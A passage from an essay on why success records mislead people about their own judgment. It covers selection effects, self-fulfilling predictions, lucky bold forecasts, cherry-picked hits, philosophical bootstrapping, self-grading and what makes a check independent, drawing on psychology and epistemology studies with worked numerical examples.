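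To find out whether his choices helped, he would have to know how the other 80 applicants would have done. Of these, 48 would have succeeded without training, and the same training would have helped 16 of the remaining 32 succeed. That makes 64 out of 80, also 80%. But the people he turned away went to work elsewhere, so he never sees this figure.

The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) wanted to explain why people are so confident in their judgment when research had found it to be poor, and in some clinical settings worthless. They modelled tasks like the employer's, in which a person makes a judgment, acts on it, and later uses the outcome to decide how good the judgment was. The success rate the person sees depends partly on the validity of the judgment, meaning how closely it tracks who would succeed. It also depends on the base rate (the share of all applicants who would succeed),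 the selection ratio (the share who get hired) and the effects of what happens to people after they are hired.

The base rate alone can make a good judge look worse than a bad one. Suppose a second employer's jobs are so demanding that only 20 of her 100 applicants could do them. She hires 20 people, gives them no training, and ten succeed. Random choice would have given her four successes, so she is a good judge of applicants. Yet her success rate is 50%, while the man with the handshakes has a rate of 80% despite having no judgment.

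The selection ratio affects the record of anyone with at least some ability. Suppose a third employer ranks 100 applicants, 60 of whom would succeed. Her top 20 include 14 who would succeed, the next 60 include 36, and the bottom 20 include 10. With the same judgment, she will see a success rate of 70% if she has 20 jobs to fill and 62.5% if she has 80.

Although training helps the firm, it also makes each success weaker evidence of good judgment. Suppose a good judge in the first employer's position would pick 15 people who would succeed without training, instead of 12. Without training, a hire is 1.25 times as likely to succeed under the good judge as under the random one (75% against 60%). If training enables half of those who would have failed to succeed, the rates rise to 87.5% and 80%, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.09.

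Reviewing their earlier model in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) reported that overconfidence in poor judgment could arise and persist under a wide range of conditions. More experience may even make it worse. They cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people registered how many times something had happened rather than the proportion of cases in which it happened. An employer who thinks like this will have 16 successes after one year and 160 after ten. He will grow more confident in judging by handshakes every year, even though his success rate has not changed and never depended on them.

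Someone who counts his successes also has to pay attention to his failures to work out a success rate, and Einhorn and Hogarth think this extra effort is one reason people stick with counts. They connect this to a general reluctance to look for evidence that one is wrong. An employer can't see how rejected applicants would have done, but people can read newspapers that oppose their political views, and few do.

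The employer could test his judgment by hiring some applicants whose handshakes he disliked, but few firms would let him. Einhorn and Hogarth cite the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's observation that experiments are the best way to learn what causes what, but also the hardest to carry out. In practice, people mostly rely on unaided intuition, the easiest but worst way to learn.

### Causing what you predict

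People can build a good record of predictions by causing the outcomes they predict. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues with his fingers before predicting that they would fall ill. He caused most of his successes himself, because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. Thomas compares him to Typhoid Mary, a cook who infected many of the people she worked for.

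Suppose the doctor predicted typhoid for 20 patients, only one of whom already had it, and infected the other 19. He would have been right all 20 times. A colleague who followed the same theory about tongues but kept his hands clean would have been right once. More practice could not have taught the doctor that his theory was wrong, because each new patient would have seemed to confirm it.

The doctor predicted typhoid very reliably by feeling patients' tongues with dirty hands, because his hands spread the disease. He thought he could detect an illness that patients already had, but his record was no evidence of that, since his predictions would have come true even if tongues revealed nothing. Anyone who relied on his supposed skill to decide which patients to isolate before he examined them would have been badly misled.

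Einhorn later called such situations "outcome-irrelevant learning structures". Einhorn and Hogarth explain that good results can be useless for correcting poor judgment, or even harmful, when people don't understand what produced them. Because the doctor didn't know how typhoid spreads, his results gave him good reason to keep doing what he was doing.

Milder versions of this are common. A teacher who decides in the first week that a pupil is gifted may give her harder work and more attention, and by the summer the pupil is ahead of the class. A manager who distrusts a new employee may give him nothing important to do and then notice that he has achieved nothing important. Both may have judged correctly, but they would have seen much the same result if they had been wrong.

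### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth distinguishes between "kind" learning environments, where people get accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" ones, where feedback is missing or biased (as summarised in *Is teaching a wicked game*, a post on the education blog Learning Spy). His example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist, who knows a lot about how weather develops and soon finds out whether each forecast was right. His example of a wicked environment is an emergency room, where the physician also knows a lot but has to decide quickly and often never learns what happened to the patient.

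The "two settings" in the title of the paper by Hogarth and colleagues are the one in which people learn something and the one in which they use it. An environment is kind if the two match closely. The employer's do not match, because he learns only from people he has hired but uses what he learns to judge every applicant. The typhoid doctor's two settings matched perfectly as long as he examined every patient himself, which is why his theory never failed. It would have failed if someone else had used it or if he had washed his hands.

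The distinction applies to tasks rather than professions. An emergency physician who puts a dislocated shoulder back in place knows within seconds whether it worked. The same physician who sends a patient home with a headache may never learn whether the cause was serious. If he hears nothing, he may assume the patient was fine, though the patient might have gone to another hospital. He could reasonably trust his treatment of shoulders much more than his diagnosis of headaches, even if he feels equally sure of both.

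Even in a kind environment, where feedback is prompt and accurate, easy questions are a poor test of skill. A meteorologist in a desert soon learns whether each forecast was right, but anyone could be right most days by predicting no rain.

### Bold predictions

Being right when nearly everyone else was wrong can still be an easy success. If only one economist predicted a financial crash, she may have known something the others didn't, or she may predict crashes all the time.

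Suppose that an extreme event happens in 5% of the periods for which two people make forecasts. A careful forecaster predicts 10% of these events and raises a false alarm in 1% of the quiet periods. A reckless one ignores the evidence and predicts an extreme event 30% of the time. Over 1,000 forecasts, they can expect these results:

| | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme events predicted | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
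| False alarms | 9.5 of 950 | 285 of 950 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 34% | 5% |
| Share of all forecasts that were right | about 95% | 68% |

The careful forecaster is much better. But when an extreme event happens, the reckless one is three times as likely to have predicted it. So if all we know about someone is that they correctly predicted an extreme event, the odds that they are reckless should triple. If we initially thought one forecaster in ten was reckless, we should now think there is a 25% chance that this one is. A second correct call would raise the chance to 50%.

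Failing to predict an extreme event is evidence here that a forecaster is careful, because the careful forecaster misses 90% of these events and the reckless one misses 70%. Correctly predicting a quiet period is also evidence of care, because the careful forecaster does so 99% of the time and the reckless one 70%. Four such predictions are enough to outweigh the evidence of recklessness from one correct forecast of an extreme event.

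Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived this kind of result from a formal model of forecasting, then tested for it in the laboratory and among professional economists. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's business school, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a striking piece of evidence predict them more often.

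A small example shows how overreaction leads to more hits. Suppose sales of new products follow a bell curve with an average of 100,000 copies and a standard deviation of 10,000. Market research estimates each product's sales with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10,000. Since half of the variation in the estimates is error, the best forecast is halfway between the estimate and the average. If the estimate is 120,000, a sensible manager should predict 110,000, but an overreacting manager predicts the full 120,000.

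Products in the top 5%, which sell more than about 116,000 copies, count as hits here. The sensible manager predicts a hit only when the research estimate is at least 133,000, while the overreacting manager predicts one whenever the estimate is above 116,000. For a product that will sell 120,000 copies, the sensible manager has a 10% chance of predicting a hit and the overreacting manager has a 64% chance. Yet the overreacting manager's forecasts are worse overall, with a typical error of 10,000 copies compared with 7,000 for the sensible manager.

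Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments. In an interview about the research, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that personality seemed to explain who made wild predictions in the laboratory. In follow-up laboratory studies, people whose wild bets paid off were on average the worst forecasters, though others remembered them for their successes.

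The professional forecasts came from a twice-yearly Wall Street Journal survey of about 50 leading economists, who predicted figures such as inflation and unemployment. Fang told the radio programme Freakonomics that she and Denrell had examined seven consecutive surveys. The economists who correctly predicted extremely good or bad outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. According to Denrell, this person's forecasts were off by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others.

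In the last survey, Sung Won Sohn came closest to the actual results. He was one of the few to predict high inflation, and he credited an intuition he developed after visiting a California company that could not make its $250 jeans fast enough to meet demand. He reasoned that people must have plenty of money if they would pay that much for jeans. Denrell notes that Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys. The jeans may have been a real clue, but anyone who trusted Sohn's intuition because of this one success would have been ignoring his two recent poor results.

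A critical reviewer on the trading website Daily Speculations reports that Denrell and Fang counted a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it differed by more than 20% from the average forecast, and that economists' success at predicting extreme outcomes had a correlation of 0.53 with their average error. The reviewer objects that forecasters who often stray far from the average will have larger errors. That may be so, but it hardly counts against Denrell and Fang's argument that the same habit produces both the hits and the errors. People who hear only about the hits will misjudge the forecaster.

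The reviewer's other complaint, that the data cover only the three years from mid-2002 to mid-2005, is more serious. All the economists were predicting the same economy, so a few surprises in those years could have decided who looked good. A correlation of 0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation in the economists' errors, so some bold forecasters could also have been good. Denrell goes too far when he says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all".

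Whether a correct bold prediction is a good or bad sign depends on how predictable the event was. In the example of the careful and reckless forecasters, a correct call favoured the reckless one because careful study revealed only 10% of extreme events in advance. If it had revealed 60%, the same call would have favoured the careful forecaster by two to one. Denrell draws a similar contrast between sprinting and trading stocks. Nobody wins the Olympic 100 metres by luck, because even qualifying takes great skill, but many things besides skill affect who makes money in the markets.

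Denrell also points out that one lucky success can make the next more likely. A firm that has a lucky year starts the next one with an advantage. If an investor becomes famous for one correct prediction, other people may copy her next purchase and push up its price. Her second success is then partly a result of her first, so she should not count it as independent evidence of skill.

He gives the example of people who thought Elvis Presley or the Beatles would fail. They were wrong, but they were probably sensible, given what anyone knew at the time. Someone who predicted that the Beatles would outsell everyone would have been right without any good reason, and might well have come to believe they could spot talent.

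### The forecaster's dilemma

Newspapers rarely examine forecasts until something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on extreme events can make the best possible forecaster look worse than an absurd one. When disaster strikes, a forecaster who always predicts calamity will look wiser to the public than one who does the job properly.

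In one simulation, 10,000 outcomes average zero and have a standard deviation of one. A "perfect" forecaster knows everything that anyone could know in advance, which accounts for a third of the variation, and the rest is noise. An "extremist" knows the same things but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster is off by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster is off by 1.35 on average and the extremist by 1.16.

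The extremist wins there because those outcomes were mostly high by chance. Neither forecaster could have foreseen the chance part, and the perfect forecaster was right not to predict it. The extremist's habit of guessing far too high happened to help whenever chance pushed the outcome up.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted rather than by what happened. In the example with careful and reckless forecasters, this means looking at every alarm each of them raised. The careful forecaster's alarms were right 34% of the time, while the reckless forecaster's were right 5% of the time, which is how often extreme events happen.

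The paper gives real cases of the public judging people by how events turned out. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior foresight. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn people about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A higher court later acquitted the scientists. The paper begins with an epigram from 1607 in which people call a man named Ancus wise because his bad advice turned out well.

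### When false alarms are worth it

A forecaster with many false alarms might reply that they never aimed to be right as often as possible. If a flood would kill thousands and evacuating means losing a day's work, a town should evacuate even when one is unlikely. The writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors take this view of disasters that could bring down a whole society, and they scorn forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give accurate probabilities for ordinary political and economic events.

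In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend the tournaments but agree that it can be right to accept many false alarms. They separate a forecaster's skill from the threshold for raising an alarm. They roughly estimate that a "superforecaster", one of the best performers in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, could catch 50% of events with false alarms in 16% of the other cases, 84% with false alarms in 50% of them, or 99% with false alarms in 90%. To catch 50% of events, an ordinary forecaster would have to accept false alarms in 31% of the other cases.

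The careful forecaster in the earlier example has about the same skill as the superforecaster but a very high threshold for predicting an extreme event. Under the standard assumptions behind the figures, she could lower that threshold until she raised false alarms in 30% of quiet periods, as the reckless forecaster does. She would then catch about 70% of extreme events, while the reckless forecaster catches 30%. But her overall accuracy would fall from 95% to about 70%, almost the same as the reckless forecaster's 68%, even though her skill had not changed.

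So neither a single hit nor overall accuracy is enough to judge someone who warns of disasters. One has to know how many disasters they caught and how many false alarms they raised, and compare their record with that of someone who raised about as many false alarms. If the careful forecaster used the lower threshold, a correct warning would count in her favour, because she would be more than twice as likely as the reckless forecaster to give one.

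Taleb's position has its own problem, because nobody can prepare for every disaster. Tetlock and colleagues argue that deciding which warnings to take seriously requires some judgment of how probable the disasters are. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop any new technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator. The same researchers admit that the methods that improve ordinary forecasts will probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping.

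Preparing for a disaster is also different from believing it will happen. A woman who thinks there is a 2% chance of a flood this year may sensibly buy insurance. If the flood comes, she was right to buy the insurance, but she did not predict the flood. If she later remembers having "known" it was coming, she credits herself with a belief she never held.

### Picking out the hits

People can also get an impressive success by having many opinions and mentioning only the ones that turned out well. Suppose someone has 30 unusual opinions about the future, each with an independent 5% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are false is 0.95^30, or 21%, so there is a 79% chance that at least one is true and a 45% chance that at least two are. With 14 such opinions, the chance that at least one is true is already better than even.

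If someone states a single odd opinion in advance and it proves true, that is reasonable evidence of insight. Suppose an insightful person's odd opinions are true 10% of the time, and most people's are true 5% of the time. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 2. But if the person had 30 opinions and tells us only that at least one was true, the ratio falls to 1.2, because an insightful person had a 96% chance of getting at least one right and anyone else had a 79% chance.

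If we then learn that the other 29 opinions were false, the evidence instead suggests that the person has no special insight. An insightful person should have had about three successes, and someone without special insight is 2.4 times as likely as an insightful person to have exactly one in 30. The person can truthfully report the success with or without mentioning the failures, and the listener should draw opposite conclusions in the two cases.

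People usually don't keep track of their failed predictions. The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that his mother, who considers herself a psychic, used to predict a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two, and he had to remind her of the other 13. Levitt explains that people whose wild predictions come true have every reason to keep mentioning them, while nobody gains much from listing someone else's failures. Even people who want to be honest with themselves may overlook their failures, since these are easier to forget than successes.

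The selection can also happen across people. Levitt mentions Joe Namath, the American football player who famously promised that his underdog New York Jets would win the Super Bowl, and was right. The host, Stephen Dubner, replied that at least one player on every losing team had probably made the same promise. Nobody remembers those players. A person whose one bold prediction comes true may have no failures to hide and still be well known only because the others who tried were wrong.

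Freakonomics also had a researcher, Hayes Davenport, check 105 sets of predictions that experts had made about American football over three seasons. The experts picked the winners of their divisions 36% of the time. A fan who merely ruled out the worst team in each division and then guessed would manage 33%. Two of the experts were far ahead of the rest, but when Dubner asked for proof that they were good and not just lucky, Davenport said he couldn't give any. If each set of predictions has a 1% chance of doing spectacularly well by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one of 105 will. (The two experts had at least not got there by being reckless, since they generally made safer predictions than their colleagues.)

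Successful examples may mislead people even when they know the examples were selected for success. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people a list of successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. The participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still influenced their bets. Checking the facts would not have helped, because every company on both lists had succeeded. The participants needed to know how many other companies had founders of each kind, and how many of those had failed.

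## Can your own judgment vouch for your own judgment?

Even a complete list of someone's predictions shows little about their judgment until somebody marks which ones came true. Often the person who made the predictions also marks them. A manager who thought a new employee was lazy also decides, a year later, whether the employee turned out to be lazy. If he uses the same judgment both times, he may give himself an excellent record however poor that judgment is.

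### The driver who never checked her gauge

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described an extreme case of this, which Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out step by step. Roxanne has never checked whether the fuel gauge in her car works. It does, but she has no reason to think so and no reason to think otherwise. One day she looks at it and reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads full.
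2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.

Roxanne does the same on other days, with other readings. After ten days, she concludes that the gauge has been right ten times out of ten and is therefore reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and they call the puzzle it raises the problem of *easy knowledge*, because nobody should be able to find out so easily that a gauge works. Roxanne never looked in the tank, so she would have given the gauge the same perfect record if it had been moving at random.

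Her mistake is surprisingly hard to find. She can see what the gauge reads, step 3 follows logically from steps 1 and 2, and inferring reliability from ten successes out of ten is ordinary induction. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, points out how strong that induction is. A gauge that has five possible readings and moves at random has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times in a row. So if Roxanne is justified in believing that the gauge was right all ten times, she can hardly stay undecided about whether it works.

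That leaves step 2 as the possible mistake, but most drivers believe their fuel gauges without testing them. Process reliabilists seem bound to approve of this, because the gauge is in fact reliable. Vogel meant the case as an objection to their view.

The same problem arises for the many philosophers who think that when something looks red, we are justified in believing that it is red unless we have a reason for doubt. In a version from Cohen's *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010), a person with no idea whether their colour vision works asks someone to hold up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so the person believes that it is red and notes that their colour vision got it right. On this view, the person can establish that their colour vision is reliable by repeating this with a few dozen cards.

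Some philosophers have tried to block only the later steps. Vogel proposed that you can't use a rule to justify believing that the rule is reliable. Cohen objects that it would be strange if you could use a rule to establish its own perfect record but not its reliability. Jonathan Weisberg proposed that if some evidence doesn't support a conclusion by itself, you can't reach that conclusion by first inferring something else from the evidence. For example, a card looking red is no evidence that your colour vision works, so on his view nothing you infer from how the card looks can be evidence of that either.

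Weisberg's rule gives the right answer about Roxanne, but Cohen shows that it allows a person to believe that the card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real colour. This is odd because the second belief adds hardly anything to the first. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) objects that Weisberg rejects too much reasoning and that milder restrictions would be enough.

### Requiring grounds in advance

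In an earlier paper, from 2002, Cohen argued that bootstrapping becomes possible when a theory lets people gain justified beliefs from a source without already having justification for thinking that the source is reliable. If people need that justification first, Roxanne's mistake is her first step, when she believes on the first day that the tank is full.

This requirement has to cover degrees of confidence as well as outright belief. Barnett imagines Alice, who visits an island where some people are always right and the rest are always wrong. She meets a man and has no idea which kind he is. When he tells her that it will rain, she becomes slightly more confident that it will, and so slightly more confident that he is always right. She never believes him outright, but she has still raised her opinion of him for no reason.

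Barnett's solution is that Alice's confidence in a source's answer should equal the source's *expected reliability*, which is the average of its possible reliabilities, weighted by their probabilities. (He assumes that she has no other evidence on the question, and that the source is equally trustworthy whether it says yes or no.) The islander's expected reliability is half of 100% plus half of 0%, or 50%, so his forecast should not affect her confidence. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing at random between yes and no, its expected reliability is half of 100% plus half of 50%, or 75%.

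Suppose Alice asks this second source 100 questions and is 75% confident in each answer. She should then expect 75 correct answers on average, which fits her initial 50% confidence that the source is perfect, because a perfect source would get 100 right and a guessing one about 50. If she is instead 90% confident in each answer, she has to expect 90 correct answers on average, which makes sense only if she is 80% sure that the source is perfect. But she has learned nothing to justify moving from 50% to 80%. People who trust their own hunches too much also raise their confidence without evidence when they count those hunches as successes.

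The requirement works well for gauges, newspapers and experts, since people can usually check these against something else, but it causes trouble when we apply it to everything. To justify trusting her eyes, Roxanne might rely on an optician's report, but she would have to read or hear the report and then remember it. If she also needs prior grounds for trusting each of these abilities, she can never start. Titelbaum reports an argument by the philosopher James Van Cleve that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, the view that we know nothing or next to nothing. According to McBride's *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, many epistemologists reject Cohen's requirement, for various reasons.

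By 2010, Cohen argued instead that people have the grounds before they investigate anything. Before seeing a card, a person can suppose that it will look red and infer from this that it will be red. They therefore already have some reason to believe that if the card looks red, it is red. The same goes for every other colour. When they look at the cards, they learn only the cards' colours. Every step of the bootstrapping is sound, but it can't make them any more justified in trusting their colour vision than they were at the start.

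Cohen admits that it is surprising if anyone can have a reason to believe something like this about the world without looking. His explanation is that taking things to be as they look is part of being rational. That is plausible for eyesight, but hardly anyone would say the same about trusting a fuel gauge, or the feel for the weather that the optimist with the picnic thinks she has.

### Tests that nobody can fail

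Titelbaum traces the trouble to an old idea in epistemology, that an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have undermined it. He describes what he calls a no-lose investigation, which meets three conditions:

1. At the start, the person has no justification for the conclusion.
2. They know that the investigation will not give them justification for thinking the conclusion false.
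3. They know that if the conclusion is true, the investigation will give them justification for believing it.

Titelbaum argues that nobody can gain justification in this way, except in a few cases, such as memory loss. In his example, the King of England hears from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. He orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, telling true ones if he has any and inventing convincing ones if he doesn't. Giacomo talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. The King still has no better reason to believe the rumour, because he would have heard much the same stories if it had been false.

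Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which people know that they are conscious could never show them that they are not, yet surely they do know. Titelbaum replies that nobody ever lacks justification for believing that they are conscious, so the first condition is not met. This seems right. A test that can give only one answer is harmless when that answer was never in doubt, but Roxanne began with no idea whether her gauge worked.

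Melchior notes that Weisberg calls this diagnosis "no risk, no gain". It is a good way to recognise a worthless test, but many tests that people can fail are nearly as bad. Cohen points out that a person can fail even the card test, because the colours might seem to change while they watch. If the colours stay the same, that is slight evidence of good colour vision. But a person who always saw red things as green would also see steady colours and pass.

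### Trust that nobody can avoid

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined whether a source of belief can ever support its own reliability and described his results as mixed but mostly optimistic. The obvious way to test perception is to collect beliefs based on it and count how many are true, but checking them requires looking, listening or touching. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston claims more generally that nobody can show perception, memory, introspection or reasoning to be reliable without relying on that same source at some point. Philosophers call an argument *epistemically circular* if it relies on the source whose reliability it is meant to show.

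Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If people may trust perception without first proving it reliable, they are justified in the beliefs that make up its record, and he saw no reason they could not conclude from that record that perception is reliable. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that this view has more problems than he recognised. The obvious one is that Roxanne could defend trusting her gauge in the same way.

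Alston also tried to defend our basic sources of belief on practical grounds, without relying on beliefs that come from them. Lammenranta, in *Circularity and Stability*, argues that the attempt fails. Working out what is practical does seem to require perception, memory and reasoning. The philosopher Richard Foley accepts the problem more openly. In his view, anyone who thinks at all has to place some trust in their own faculties that no argument can fully support.

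The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, whom Barnett quotes, said that using reasoning to prove that reasoning is trustworthy is like asking a man whose honesty is in doubt whether he is honest. The philosopher Keith DeRose replied that people sometimes discover a faculty's faults by using that faculty, so a favourable result may be some evidence that it is reliable. Barnett calculates how strong that evidence is. Suppose an islander is equally likely to be always right or to answer at random, and he says that he is always right. The chance that he is always right should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, because a man answering at random would have said so only half the time. But if he is equally likely to be always right, always wrong or answering at random, his expected reliability stays at 50%, because a man who was always wrong would also have claimed to be always right.

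Barnett thinks that people may be able to trust their own faculties without prior grounds, though they can't do so with outside sources such as gauges. Even if he is right, this doesn't excuse a person who trusts an untested hunch just because it is their own. Nobody can think without memory and reasoning, but a juror can do without her feeling that she can recognize a guilty face. She can also use other abilities to check that feeling, for example by finding out how many of the people who struck her as guilty were later cleared by good evidence.

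### Disagreeing with an equal

Two friends watch a horse race, and each thinks the other is just as good at judging a close finish. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other equally confident that Horse B did. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that each should now think it only 50% likely that their own answer is right.

If the first friend instead stays 70% confident that she was right, she has some evidence that she is the better judge, since she probably got this race right and he probably got it wrong. If they disagree about 20 races and she is 70% confident about each, she should be about 95% sure that she was right about most of them (treating the races as independent). She could become sure that she is the better judge without seeing an official result. Elga thinks this is absurd and compares it to bootstrapping. She has done what Roxanne did, except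 that she trusted her own judgment instead of a gauge.

Suppose a woman and her friend judge the same races and their lists of winners differ. Some philosophers hold that she may keep her opinion if she in fact judged the evidence correctly. Elga replies that even if she judged the races far better than her friend, comparing their lists gives her no evidence that she did. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, compares the problem to two thermometers that give different readings. If people should treat their own and others' beliefs this way, it seems they can't favour their own unless they already had reason to think them more accurate. White suggests that considerations of probability may make this less troubling than it looks.

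Elga thinks that when two friends disagree, each should set aside her own reasoning about the question and ask how likely she would have been to be right in such a disagreement. This doesn't always mean meeting halfway. If a woman knows that her friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day is very hot, she may favour her own answer. Elga also discusses an example from David Christensen in which two friends split the bill for a modest dinner. One makes it $28 each and the other $280. The first can reasonably trust her own answer, because even before doing the sum she would have expected any answer that seemed crazy to her to be wrong.

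Elga's treatment of political disagreement is less convincing. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of it. Elga concludes that Ann doesn't regard Beth as an equal on abortion and so needn't give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own. But Ann judged Beth's answers to those other questions by comparing them with her own. If she had no independent reason to think herself the better judge of souls or rights, she seems to have done over several questions what Elga said nobody could do over several races. Perhaps Ann can reasonably keep her opinions anyway, since she has to start from somewhere, but that doesn't give her a record of being right where Beth was wrong.

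### Passing three errors in four

Few people are as uncritical as Roxanne. Most people notice some of their mistakes, which makes the way they grade themselves seem fair. Suppose a woman makes 100 predictions about her friends' marriages, and 60 of them are right. She recognises all 60, but she also counts 75% of her errors as correct. For instance, she predicted that one couple would separate, and when they stay together, she decides that they have separated in all but name. She therefore adds 30 of her 40 errors to her 60 real successes and gives herself a score of 90%.

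In general, if r is the share of her predictions that are right and m is the share of her errors that she passes, then:

apparent score = r + (1 − r) × m

Roxanne counts every error as correct, so m is 100% and her gauge scores 100% however reliable it really is. If m were 75%, a person who was never right would still score 75%, and one who was right 80% of the time would score 95%.

This kind of marking makes successes much weaker evidence. Suppose the woman wants to know whether she is right 80% of the time or only 60%. Ten independent successes, marked correctly, would multiply the odds in favour of 80% by about 18. If she marks her own predictions, the likelihood ratio of each success falls from 0.8/0.6 to 0.95/0.9, and ten successes multiply the odds by only 1.7. By NIST's sample-size formula, she would need 184 predictions to tell the two rates apart, compared with 33 if somebody marked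 them accurately.

Each error she admits is as informative as it would be with perfect marking, but she has fewer of them to learn from. A person who is right 60% of the time makes twice as many errors as one who is right 80% of the time. If both mistakenly mark three in four of their errors as correct, the first still admits twice as many. So each admitted error halves the odds that she is the better forecaster, just as it would if she caught every error.

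If she knew what share of her errors she passed, she could work backwards from 90% to her real score of 60%. But she can't count the errors she fails to notice, and a small change in that share greatly changes the result. With a score of 90%, she was right half the time if she passes 80% of her errors, and never right if she passes 90%. Honesty doesn't solve the problem, because she may sincerely believe that the couple have separated in all but name.

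### What makes a check independent

The usual advice to Roxanne is to put a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum remarks that philosophers recommend independent checks like this one without saying much about what makes them independent. Independence can't require Roxanne to stop relying on herself, because she reads the gauge and the dipstick with the same eyes. The dipstick doesn't have to be perfect either.

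What matters is that when the gauge is wrong, the dipstick is not especially likely to be wrong in the same way. For any actual level of fuel, the chance of each dipstick reading should be the same whatever the gauge reads:

P(dipstick reading | fuel level, gauge reading) = P(dipstick reading | fuel level)

Suppose a good gauge is right 95% of the time and a broken one picks one of five levels at random. Suppose also that the dipstick is right 90% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to show any of the other four levels. A good gauge will agree with the dipstick 86% of the time and a broken one 20% of the time, so each agreement multiplies the odds that the gauge is good by about 4.3. If Roxanne starts at even odds, three agreements in a row should make her about 99% confident that the gauge works. She could not justify that confidence by reading the gauge alone, however many times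 she read it.

Now suppose her brother checks the dipstick for her, but half the time he skips it and tells her what the gauge reads. A good gauge will agree with his reports 93% of the time and a broken one 60% of the time. Each agreement now multiplies the odds that the gauge is good by only about 1.5, so she needs ten agreements to learn as much as she would from three independent ones. If he always copied the gauge, she would learn nothing from any number of agreements. Partly independent checks are therefore still useful, but it takes more of them to establish the same thing.

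The same applies to the woman who predicts what will happen to her friends' marriages. Suppose she asks a second person to mark her predictions and counts as correct only those they both accept. He is as lenient as she is, passing every correct prediction and 75% of the errors. If he passes errors for reasons unrelated to hers, only 56% of her errors will get past them both, and her score will fall from 90% to 82.5%. But if he heard her account of each marriage before marking the predictions, he may pass exactly the errors she passed, leaving her score at 90%.

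## Do people take lucky success as a sign of ability?

Calling a coin toss takes no skill. Someone who believes they are good at it is exactly as likely to be right as anyone else, so a correct call has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change their self-trust. Coin tosses are therefore useful for studying the self-trust error, because any increase in confidence after a correct call of a fair coin is a mistake. With most other methods, one would first have to work out how much confidence a success justified.

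In 1975, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Jane Roth asked undergraduates to call 30 coin tosses and secretly arranged for everyone to be right exactly 15 times. Only the order of right and wrong calls differed. One group was right on seven of the first eight tosses and did badly towards the end. Another had the same sequence in reverse, and a third had its successes spread evenly. The early winners rated their ability to predict tosses higher than the other two groups did.

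Langer and Roth told the students that the study was about how subtle social cues affect performance, and an experimenter tossed the coin in front of them while they called it in the air. The students might reasonably have thought that some cue could help them predict the toss. The experiment also compared early success with late success, rather than more success with less, so it may be better evidence about first impressions than about luck.

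Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the experiment online with 289 people. An animated woman asked "Heads or tails?", participants pressed a key, and the program showed whatever result the sequence required. At the end, participants answered the same five questions as the original students. The table compares the early winners with the late winners. The Bayes factor is the probability of the answers if the two groups really differ, divided by their probability if the groups do not.

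| Question | Early winners' lead | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| How good are you at predicting these outcomes? (0 to 100) | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| How well would you do if distracted? (0 to 100) | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| How much would you improve with practice? (0 to 100) | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| How many of the 30 did you get right? | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| How many of the next 100 would you get right? | 5.7 | 3.3 |

Eben and colleagues decided in advance to treat a Bayes factor above 10 as decisive, and none of the five questions reached that threshold. On the most direct question, how good people thought they were, the answers were almost as probable if luck had made no difference as if it had. The largest factor was for how many correct calls people remembered, which is not a question about ability. Adding the five answers together gave a factor of 6, but the researchers thought of doing this only after seeing the results.

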